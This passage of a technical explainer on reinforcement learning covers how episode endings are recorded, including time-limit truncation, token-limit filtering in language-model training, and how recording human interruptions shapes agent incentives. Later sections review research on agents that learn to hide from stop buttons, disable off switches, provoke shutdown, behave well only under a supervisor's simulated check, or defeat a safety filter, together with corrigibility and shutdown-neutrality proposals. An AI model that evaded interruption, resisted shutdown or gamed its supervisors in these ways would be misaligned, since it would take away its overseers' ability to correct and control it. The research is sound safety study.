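which removes the continuation value at every ending. Pardo and colleagues got round the problem by removing Gym's time limit and handling resets themselves. Three years later, Rudin and colleagues still had to modify the interface, and they noted that Stable-Baselines, a popular collection of learning algorithms, ignored the distinction.

Tutorials spread the mistake. On 21 July 2022, the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard algorithm that many beginners learn first). Only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled timeouts correctly. The Farama Foundation explains that Google had designed a different interface for that library, one that returns a discount factor on each step instead of "done".

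The maintainers considered copying this design or replacing "done" with a special value that carried the extra information. Either change would have let old programs keep running without an error message, so programmers would have had no prompt to fix them. In addition, a discount factor belongs to the learning method, and Gym was meant to describe only the environment.

From version 0.26, Gym instead returned "terminated" and "truncated" as separate signals, and Gymnasium kept the change. Each step now returns five values instead of four, so programs written for the old interface need rewriting. The correct target is

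$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

The Farama Foundation published its full explanation in October 2023, five years after the paper by Pardo and colleagues. A programmer can still repeat the old mistake by combining the two signals into one. No interface can determine whether a given safety stop is part of the task, so the designer has to decide.

### Cutting episodes short on purpose

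Some training programs automatically end an episode when it no longer appears worth continuing. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called LEAST ("learn to stop"). It compares ordinary training to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people carry on with something because of what they have already put into it. The comparison is loose, since an ordinary agent carries on only because its program gives it no way to stop.

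LEAST keeps the value estimates from recent episodes, sorted by step number. At step 200, for example, it compares the current estimate with the median estimate at step 200 in those episodes. It also measures how far off the learner's predictions are at this point. If values are positive, it stops the episode when

$$\hat{Q}_i < \omega_i \times \text{median}(Q_i), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\text{median error at step } i}{\text{current error}}$$

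Suppose the median value is 50 and the current estimate is 40. If the current error is typical, $\omega_i$ is 1, the threshold is 50, and the episode stops. If the error is twice the usual size, the threshold falls to 25 and the episode continues, because the agent still has something to learn there. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues also multiplied the weight by about 0.5, which makes stopping rarer.

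The first tests of LEAST used mazes with long dead ends. As the mazes got longer, the score of an agent trained with SAC fell to about 60 out of 100, while the same agent with LEAST did nearly as well as before. LEAST also improved three learning algorithms on four simulated robots, although results varied more between runs. The experimenters chose tasks that standard algorithms handle badly. Part of the gain may come from extra exploration, because LEAST adds random noise to the agent's actions when early stops become frequent.

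On the four-legged Ant, LEAST did better when it began stopping episodes later in training. The average score was about 5,500 when it started after 250,000 training steps and about 6,800 when it started after 750,000. The score also fell to about 4,700 when LEAST began with only 50 past episodes for comparison instead of 250. A stopping rule that relies on value estimates can do harm when those estimates are poor. In a long task whose reward comes only at the end, an untrained agent will underrate the early steps, and stopping there can keep it from ever finding the reward.

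A stop by LEAST comes from the training program, so it should count as a truncation. The published pseudocode is consistent with this, since it stores no end-of-episode marker and always includes the next state's value in the target, but it is too abbreviated to show how the program handles real falls. If the stops were coded as terminations, the effect would depend on the sign of the rewards. With positive rewards, a state that looked slightly worse than average would lose its continuation value, look even worse and trigger more stops. With negative rewards, agents could learn to seek out the situations that get them stopped.

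*LexiHorizon* (2026) applies a simpler rule to language models that search for information over many steps. When an attempt gets too long, the program discards it and restarts the model from the original question, up to a fixed number of times. This is meant to help models that keep rewording a search that isn't working. Length is a cruder test than a value estimate, because a difficult search may need many steps even when it is going well.

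### Answers cut off at a token limit

Developers also limit how many tokens a language model can write during training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes termination in this setting as the model producing a token that marks the end of its answer. If the model reaches the limit first, the developer has to decide how to treat the unfinished answer. GRPO can't use partial-episode bootstrapping because it has no value function to estimate the reward the rest of the answer would have earned.

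When an answer reaches the time limit unfinished, many developers score it as a failure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, anything else earns −1, and a group of 16 answers contains 4 correct, 8 wrong and 4 unfinished ones. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so GRPO gives correct answers a score of 1.73 and both wrong and unfinished ones a score of −0.58. Training then makes every step of an unfinished answer less likely, even if the answer was a sound proof two lines from its conclusion.

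*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested a remedy called overlong filtering, which leaves unfinished answers out of the update. When its developers added this to plain GRPO, a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36 percent, and training became more stable. They later added a graded penalty for length $L$:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

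A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. Accuracy rose from 38 to 41 percent with this penalty. Training already included the filtering and another improvement, so the result doesn't show what the penalty would do alone.

### When filtering helps

Filtering seems to help most when the limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports training a model in stages with increasing token limits. The benefit of filtering shrank at 16,000 tokens and vanished at 24,000, and at 32,000 the model did better without it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering improved results on short and medium-length problems but did little for long ones. At high limits, filtering mostly removed answers that repeated themselves and would never have ended.

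This suggests that a tight limit cuts off many answers that were going well, while a generous one mainly cuts off answers that were unlikely to succeed. Tests of finished models support this. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled a small model's limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that most answers over the first limit also exceeded the second. A high limit can still cut off some answers that would have succeeded. In *GVS5H* (2026), a coding evaluation, Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs. Raising the limit to 250,000 lifted its score from 66.8 to 70.0 percent.

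Filtering also means that a model about to fail does better by writing until the limit. In the group of 16, a wrong answer scores −0.58, but an unfinished answer is left out. *VL Norm* (2025) found that filtering led to the longest answers of the methods it compared, and suggests this as the reason. The graded penalty led to the shortest answers, which limited exploration. Neither technique improved results on the number puzzle in that test.

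Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, measured the side effect by varying how many unfinished answers they left out while training models to write code. The more they left out, the faster answers grew towards the limit and the less varied they became. When they left out all unfinished answers, performance rose quickly at first and then fell. The best results came from leaving out a random share of the unfinished answers whose last 128 tokens did not repeat the 128 before them, so that a model stuck in a loop was still punished.

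Filtering can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which filtering removed most of each batch and learning stalled. Raising the token limit solved the problem.

### Teaching a model to work within a budget

If developers keep penalizing unfinished answers at a fixed limit, the limit in effect becomes part of the task. A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so it has the information to learn roughly when it will reach the limit, much like an agent that is given the elapsed time. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers exceeded the 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and fewer did later. *PAEC* acknowledges that the limit may have selected against long reasoning. ThinkPrune, a method in the survey, deliberately selects against it by giving zero reward to any answer over a limit that it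 tightens each round.

Training a model to reason more briefly can help it. In the first stage of training for *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy dropped and then recovered to about where it had started, but skipping this stage led to worse results later. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests that the model learned to reason more compactly, which left it more room when the limit rose. The danger is that a model keeps stopping early on tasks that need more work.

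In some tasks, the developer can judge unfinished work directly. A coding agent edits files as it works, so a program can test them even if the agent runs out of time before declaring that it has finished. *FrogNano* (2026) gives such an agent half the usual reward if its code is correct when it reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time. The agent still gets some credit for a good solution and has a reason to finish promptly. However, an agent that was one edit away from a solution gets no credit. Bootstrapping handles that case with a value estimate.

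A developer can also tell the model its budget. LCPO, another method in the survey, states a target length in the prompt and trains the model both to answer correctly and to keep to the target. Because the target can vary between prompts, the model can learn to give a quick answer when the target is short and attempt a longer one when it is long. A model trained under a single unstated limit has no such cue and may stop just as early when the limit is ten times higher.

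## What does an agent learn when people interrupt it during training?

When a person presses a robot's stop button, the training program usually has to record the stop using signals it already has, such as a reward, a termination or a truncation. The designer's choice of signal affects whether the robot learns to avoid stops, cause them or ignore them.

### One stop, three recordings

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building and passes a desk where a person with a stop button halts it half the time to let colleagues through. The robot can instead go behind some shelves, where the person seldom sees it and stops it only 10 percent of the time. It can also knock over a bin, which raises the chance of a stop to 90 percent. Either action reduces the reward by 1. If nobody stops the robot, the rest of the episode is worth $C$.

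Let $X$ be the value the learner assigns to a stop. As with a move that risks a fall, a route with a stop probability of $p$ is worth $(1-p)\,C + pX$, minus any penalty for taking it. The robot gains by avoiding stops if $X$ is less than $C$ and by causing them if $X$ is greater. If the program records a stop as a termination, $X$ is 0, or −5 if the stop carries a penalty of 5. If it records a truncation, the learner bootstraps from where the robot stood, as it would at an artificial time limit, so $X$ equals $C$ if the value estimate is correct. The table shows what each route is worth when later steps bring rewards ($C = 10$) and when they bring penalties ($C = -10$).

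| Recording | $C$ | Past the desk | Behind the shelves | Over the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination worth 0 | 10 | 5 | **8** | 0 |
| Termination worth 0 | −10 | −5 | −10 | **−2** |
| Termination, penalty of 5 | 10 | 2.5 | **7.5** | −4.5 |
| Termination, penalty of 5 | −10 | −7.5 | −10.5 | **−6.5** |
| Truncation | 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| Truncation | −10 | **−10** | −11 | −11 |

With a plain termination, the robot hides from the person when later rewards are positive and provokes a stop when they are negative. Adding a penalty to the termination strengthens the incentive to hide. When later rewards are negative, a penalty of 5 is too small to protect the bin, a penalty of exactly 10 removes the incentive to either provoke or avoid a stop, and a penalty of 20 makes the robot hide behind the shelves. With truncation, the robot takes the ordinary route whether later rewards are positive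 or negative.

Robot-learning systems nevertheless penalize interruptions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a person takes over and doesn't assume that the person's corrections are nearly optimal. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also penalizes takeovers, but only at the first step, because the person is driving after that. It assumes that people intervene only when the agent behaves badly. The person at the desk stops the robot for other reasons, so the same penalty would teach the robot to hide.

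An episode can continue after a person takes over. HIL-SERL, another system that *UniIntervene++* describes, stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. *Q-OIL* (2026) adds a bonus to the steps where a person intervenes, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. But bootstrapping would pass the bonus back to earlier steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 1 would add 0.9 to the target for the previous step, which may be the mistake that made the person intervene. *Q-OIL* therefore keeps two value estimates. The one that guides the policy includes the bonus but bootstraps from the other, which counts only task rewards, so the bonus doesn't reach earlier steps.

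### What truncation depends on

Truncation removes the incentive only if the learner correctly estimates the value of the place where the stop happened. If it estimates 5 instead of 10, the shelves become the best route again, at 8.5 against 7.5 for the desk. If it estimates 15, the bin becomes the best route, at 13.5 against 12.5. As with the virtual fence around the stairwell, experience can't correct these errors if people always stop the robot there.

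Truncation also discards any warning in the stop, so the designer has to penalize a near miss separately.

Designers might instead turn off learning whenever someone presses the button, or hide the button from the robot's sensors. According to *Enter the Matrix* (2017), neither is enough for an agent with sophisticated ways to sense and act. An agent that happens to lock a door or block the operator will find that its trials last longer and earn more reward, even if it has never detected the button.

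### Utility indifference

An older proposal removes the incentive by changing what the agent maximises. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it values being blown up as much as carrying on. Armstrong therefore changes its utility function $u$, which gives a value to every possible course of events, in the cases where a chosen event $X$ happens:

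$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

Here $E_1$ is the set of futures in which the event happens, $E_0$ is the set with the same past in which it doesn't, and $U$ is the average utility of a set. Subtracting $U(E_1)$ brings the average for $E_1$ to zero, and adding $U(E_0)$ makes it equal to the average for $E_0$. For the parcel robot, a stop is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10, so the correction adds 10 to the stop. An accurate bootstrapped estimate adds the same amount. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes safe interruptibility in much the same way, with the agent updating after an interruption as if it had received its expected reward.

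Armstrong preferred the event to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay fixed. A person's decision to press a button doesn't have a fixed probability, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied that case. In their model the agent acts once, people press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They prove that if shutting down is worth too little, the agent will pay to prevent the press, and if it is worth too much, the agent will pay to cause it. They then add a correction that depends on the agent's first action $a$:

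$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

$U_N$ is the utility function for normal operation, and $U_S$ is the one for shutting down. The corrected agent shuts down when people press the button, and it won't give up anything just to change the chance of a press.

The agent also won't make even a small effort to keep the button working. In one example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command takes a little effort. The agent skips this step however much damage the machines might do after a shutdown, because the correction compensates it for any loss it would suffer then. This objection applies to truncation too. If the route behind the shelves were slightly quicker, the parcel robot would take it, even though the person could no longer stop the robot there.

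Soares and colleagues also found that the corrected agent may press its own shutdown button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value when it isn't pressed would be 10. The correction gives shutdown the same value, so building the arm is worth 10 however the coin lands. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of a theory that recommends actions because they are signs of good outcomes, even when the actions don't cause those outcomes.

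Bootstrapping avoids this problem if the agent's state includes the result of the toss. The agent then values a press after tails at 0, which is what continuing after tails would be worth. If the state leaves out the result, the agent continues from that state only after heads, so the estimate rises to 10 and the problem returns.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns 0. Ignoring travel time, fetching a box is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by staying indoors, although the designer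 considers fetching boxes more important.

In their framework, an interruption makes the robot follow a different policy for a while, such as standing still. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the imposed one, the robot's behaviour in state $s$ is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

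The function $I(s)$ sets how strongly interruptions apply in each state, and $\theta_t$ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect once someone has pressed the button. A policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi}\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. The values here are for the situations that the interrupted robot actually reaches, and they assume no further interruptions, with $\pi^*$ as the best policy in that case. However often people have interrupted the robot, it must eventually learn to act as well as if nobody would ever do so again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

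Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, using the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target uses the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. If a person then makes the robot stand still, the target for the previous step doesn't change. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that really came next:

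$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Sarsa updates its estimate for each action using the value of the next action the agent actually takes. If a person imposed that next action, its low value lowers the estimate for the step before. Sarsa therefore learns how good its policy is with interruptions included.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$ to prove that this can change the result. One option gives 0.9 on every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. The other gives 1 on every step, for a total of 2 without interruptions, but leads to a state where an interruption forces a move that gives 0. If interruptions there take effect at least half the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75. Q-learning still chooses the second option, while Sarsa chooses the first. Their fix, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the robot's own policy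 rather than the imposed one.

These proofs assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions can break the last assumption. If a person always stops the robot at a doorway, it never learns what is on the other side, so $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise slowly.

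One schedule that works sets $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state and reduces random exploration at a matching rate. If every visit calls for an interruption, the robot ignores about one in ten around the hundredth visit and one in a hundred around the ten-thousandth. By then it has ignored about 200 interruptions in total, which may be acceptable in a simulation but is hardly acceptable for a robot at the top of a staircase. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same gradual increase in $\theta$ for several agents that learn together and that people can interrupt separately.

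Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. High intelligence alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist interruption. The result doesn't cover every algorithm, and they leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily gain the property. They also note that the property is the wrong goal for scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down any box it is carrying beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

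### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested these predictions in a small grid. The agent loses 1 point on every step and gets 50 for reaching a goal. The shorter path runs through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption.

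If the direct path takes 10 steps and the button adds 4, the direct path yields 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −30. The button path always yields 36. An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects should therefore press the button, while a safely interruptible agent should ignore it.

The experimenters trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly using the rewards it collects, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did not, but its result depended on how the program stored interrupted moves. The interruption held the agent in place by replacing its move left with a move up, and the experimenters had to change Rainbow's code to store the move up. If the program had stored the move left, Rainbow would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails, which is a reason to press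 the button.

In a second grid, by contrast, the agent should take changes to its actions into account. It can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90 percent of its moves are random. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran both tests with other algorithms, using a smaller whisky grid. The first three rows of the table come from the 2017 experiments and the other four from the 2021 experiments.

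| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | Yes | Not tested |
| Rainbow | No | Yes |
| Rainbow with Sarsa's target | Not reported | No |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, and Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Evolution strategies make random changes to a policy and favour those that raise total reward. None of the algorithms passed both tests, because each one either accounts for altered actions in both tests or ignores them in both. A designer can still get both right with Q-learning by having the program store the executed action at the off switch and the intended action after the whisky. The agent will then ignore the interruption but learn that drinking makes its moves unreliable.

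Leike and colleagues explained the results by dividing algorithms into on-policy ones, which learn about the policy they follow, and off-policy ones, which can learn about a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is an exception, because it is on-policy but ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the equation it is designed to satisfy, which small changes can alter. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it bootstraps, and with three steps it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The experimenters had to reduce the number of steps to one to get the behaviour in the table.

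### A supervisor who checks the policy first

Some agents can avoid interruptions by changing how they appear to a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt model this by letting the chance that each action is carried out depend on the agent's whole policy, not just on the action it picks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their causal diagram to show that the agent sees the state but not whether someone will override its choice.

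In their test, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The average returns below follow from these rewards, without discounting.

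| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa accounted for later interruptions but not for an override of its current action, so it avoided the supervised task without learning to do it properly. A policy that always chose reality and completed the task would have averaged 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be the most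 useful one, because the supervisor can learn from its failures that the reward function has a flaw.

### Learning to drive from takeovers

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used human stops as the main source of feedback. They trained a small two-seat electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road, using one camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver braked, steered, accelerated or pressed the emergency stop. The episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour.

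The program used a single "done" signal for every ending, so it treated a takeover as a termination with a value of zero. Since the car earned positive reward for moving, it learned to avoid takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving forever at a constant speed was worth only ten times the reward for one step. The experimenters also found in a simulator that ending episodes before small errors became large ones produced better policies.

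Some stops were not caused by bad driving, such as those made when another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then select "undo", which deleted the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. This kept the model from associating other cars with failure, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting episodes can introduce its own bias. If the safety driver deletes every run in which traffic appears, the model learns only from empty roads. Recording the stop as a truncation would have kept the driving data from before it.

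The table gives the best result for each model. The last row added a network that compressed the camera images.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training time | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | – | – | 34 |
| Driving straight | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

The car learned to follow a lane from takeovers, at least on one short road. Kendall and colleagues foresaw two problems with using the method more widely. A car that maximises the distance between takeovers may avoid hard manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic. And as the car improves, takeovers become rarer, so it has less to learn from.

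### A passenger who loses patience

A safety driver may react to a single error, but a passenger's discomfort can build up over several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination MDP. Every action has a hidden cost $c$ to the passenger, and at step $h$ the passenger ends the episode with probability

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\Big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

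The number $b$ is the passenger's patience. If $b$ is 5 and each rough manoeuvre has a cost of 1, the chance of a stop at each step is 0.7 percent at first, 12 percent after three rough manoeuvres and 50 percent after five. Costs can also be negative, so pleasant driving can make up for earlier mistakes. The agent receives no reward after a stop.

The agent can learn the costs without observing them, because every step without a stop is also evidence. If the passenger doesn't stop the car during a hundred lane changes, lane changes probably have a low cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the estimated cost of an action in a given state becomes more accurate the more often the agent tries that action there. Learning is slow if the passenger almost always or almost never stops the car, because one more rough manoeuvre then hardly changes the chance of a stop.

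Their practical algorithm, TermPG, repeats the following steps:

1. The agent drives for several episodes.
2. The program cuts the recordings into windows of recent steps and labels each by whether the passenger stopped the car at the end.
3. Three neural networks learn to predict these labels by assigning a cost to each step and adding the costs up.
4. The program takes the lowest of the three predictions for each step and gives the agent the running total as an extra input.
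5. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy, using the predicted chance of a stop as a discount.

Taking the lowest prediction encourages the agent to try manoeuvres when the networks disagree about how much the passenger minds them. If $K$ is the running total now and $K'$ the total after the next action, the target in the last step is

$$y = r + \big[1-\rho(K-b)\big]\,Q(s',a',K')$$

*CaT* also multiplied future reward by the chance that the episode continues, but the designer set that chance from known limits, whereas TermPG learns it from the passenger.

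The main tests used a driving game on a five-lane road, where the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the agent collecting coins. In the other, five people watched recordings and marked where "continual discomfort" would make them stop the car. A model trained on their 512 stops was then used to simulate the passenger. The table gives average reward over five runs. "Policy gradient" is an ordinary algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

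| Method | Dislikes coins | Modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with memory | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for predicted discomfort | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| TermPG without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Predicting the stops helped more than a fixed penalty, and the best version of TermPG also beat the best alternative on four simplified Atari games. Training took about two thirds longer. The extra penalty for discomfort gave the highest score with the passenger modelled on people but lowered the score with the one who disliked coins, so designers would have to tune it for each task. The scores count only reward from the game, so a higher score shows that the agent collected reward for longer or collected it faster, but not that it made passengers more comfortable.

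### Better driving or less supervision

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error on 10 percent of its trips, and the safety driver notices and takes over in 80 percent of those cases. Takeovers then happen on 8 percent of trips. The car can halve that rate by making half as many errors, or by making errors that the driver is half as likely to notice. If the program records takeovers as terminations, both changes increase the car's return by the same amount, provided the errors don't otherwise affect its reward. What the car learns depends on which change its actions can produce and how much reward it gives up in the process.

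Kendall and colleagues' car could only steer and set its speed on a road without turnings, so staying in the lane was almost the only way to avoid a takeover. In the off-switch grid, the chance of an interruption does not depend on how well the agent moves, so the agent can lower it only by interfering with the interruption. A car that avoids takeovers by avoiding right turns in traffic becomes less useful, without driving better or interfering with the takeovers.

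The passenger is a harder case. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that passengers may find safe driving frightening, because an automated car can do things a human driver can't. Leaving a wider gap would then make the passenger more comfortable without making the trip safer. Most people would still count that as good service. But in the researchers' driving game, the passenger forgets costs after 30 of the agent's decisions. With the patience of 5 used above, one risky overtake every 30 decisions keeps the total cost at about 1 and the chance of a stop below 2 percent per step. The agent can therefore learn to space out its risks instead of giving them up.

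An agent may also learn to fool whatever is watching it. Langlois and Everitt cite an agent, from work by Saunders and colleagues, that learned to defeat a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions. The filter was a program standing in for a person, so this isn't evidence that the agent could have fooled people.

A falling number of interventions therefore doesn't show by itself that an agent has improved, since a tired or distracted operator would also intervene less. *GAINS* (2026), which presents a method for learning robot tasks from inconsistent human interventions, reports that the share of steps under human control fell during training for every method it compared. It interprets this as a sign of better performance. That is plausible because the robots also needed fewer steps to finish their tasks, which a less attentive operator wouldn't explain.

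Designers can reduce the ambiguity by penalizing the error instead of the person's reaction to it. If the car receives a penalty of 10 for leaving the lane whether or not the safety driver notices, and the program records the takeover itself as a truncation, the car gains nothing when the driver misses the error. This requires a sensor that detects the errors people care about. A camera may be enough to detect a lane departure, but the designer may have no measure of a passenger's discomfort except the passenger's decision to stop the car.

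## Can training make an agent indifferent to being shut down?

Recording each stop as a truncation can keep a robot from learning to avoid or provoke stops during training. A designer may also want an agent to accept permanent shutdown once it is in use, including kinds that never occurred in training.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out what an ideal agent would do about its own death. The agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. At each step AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward, and predicts what comes next by weighing every environment that a computer could simulate. Unusually, the probabilities it assigns to all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

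Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If two observations could follow an action, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the chance that no observation comes and the agent can't act again. The value of an action is a sum over the observations that might follow, so the missing 0.1 adds nothing to it. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. Nobody chose that zero, but it affects the agent's choices even if the agent has no concept of death.

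As with other terminations, the agent's behavior then depends on the sign of the rewards. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if they are all negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the result about seeking death assumes an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and no trained agent fits that description.

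An agent that has to learn about its environment faces another problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two worlds that are identical except that one of them kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. If it survives ten steps, its belief in the deadly world falls to 26 percent, even if it is in that world. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path falls to zero, though it may still predict death from a cliff it has never stepped off. Training in episodes removes this problem, because a robot can learn from thousands of falls.

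### Why a tie is fragile

Neither sign makes the agent indifferent. A designer could try to make stopping and continuing worth the same, as a penalty of exactly 10 did for the parcel robot, but even a slight change to either value would break the tie. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Utility indifference keeps the two values equal by recalculating a correction for every situation.

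In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the condition that a slight improvement to one option always breaks a tie. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of equal length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent up to its shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

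A parcel robot that satisfied POST would always deliver five parcels in an hour rather than four, and nine in two hours rather than eight. It would choose at random between delivering five in one hour and eight in two, and also between five in one hour and nine in two. No single scale of value can represent these choices, since five parcels would have to tie with both eight and nine, even though the robot prefers nine to eight.

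Agents in use seldom choose the length of a run directly. They choose between actions that make different lengths more or less likely, so the proposal doesn't require them to choose at random whether to obey a stop button, which would be useless. Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, makes the agent neutral, meaning that it won't give anything up to shift those probabilities. Suppose the robot has a 50 percent chance of being stopped after one hour. If it works normally, it delivers five parcels in a one-hour run and nine in a two-hour run, an average of seven. If it spends time evading the person with the button, it delivers four or eight, but its chance of a second hour rises to 90 percent, for an average of 7.6. An agent that maximises the average evades the person. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length, five parcels with four and nine with eight, so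 it keeps working.

The argument holds only if the agent has to give something up to resist. If evading the person required no sacrifice, a neutral robot might do it at random. It would also take a hidden route that was quicker, as a robot trained with truncation would. A reply in the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents* also concedes that POST alone wouldn't stop an agent from creating other agents if that helped it at every possible length. The reply adds that the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep them secret, so people could probably notice.

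### Rewarding a varied choice of lengths

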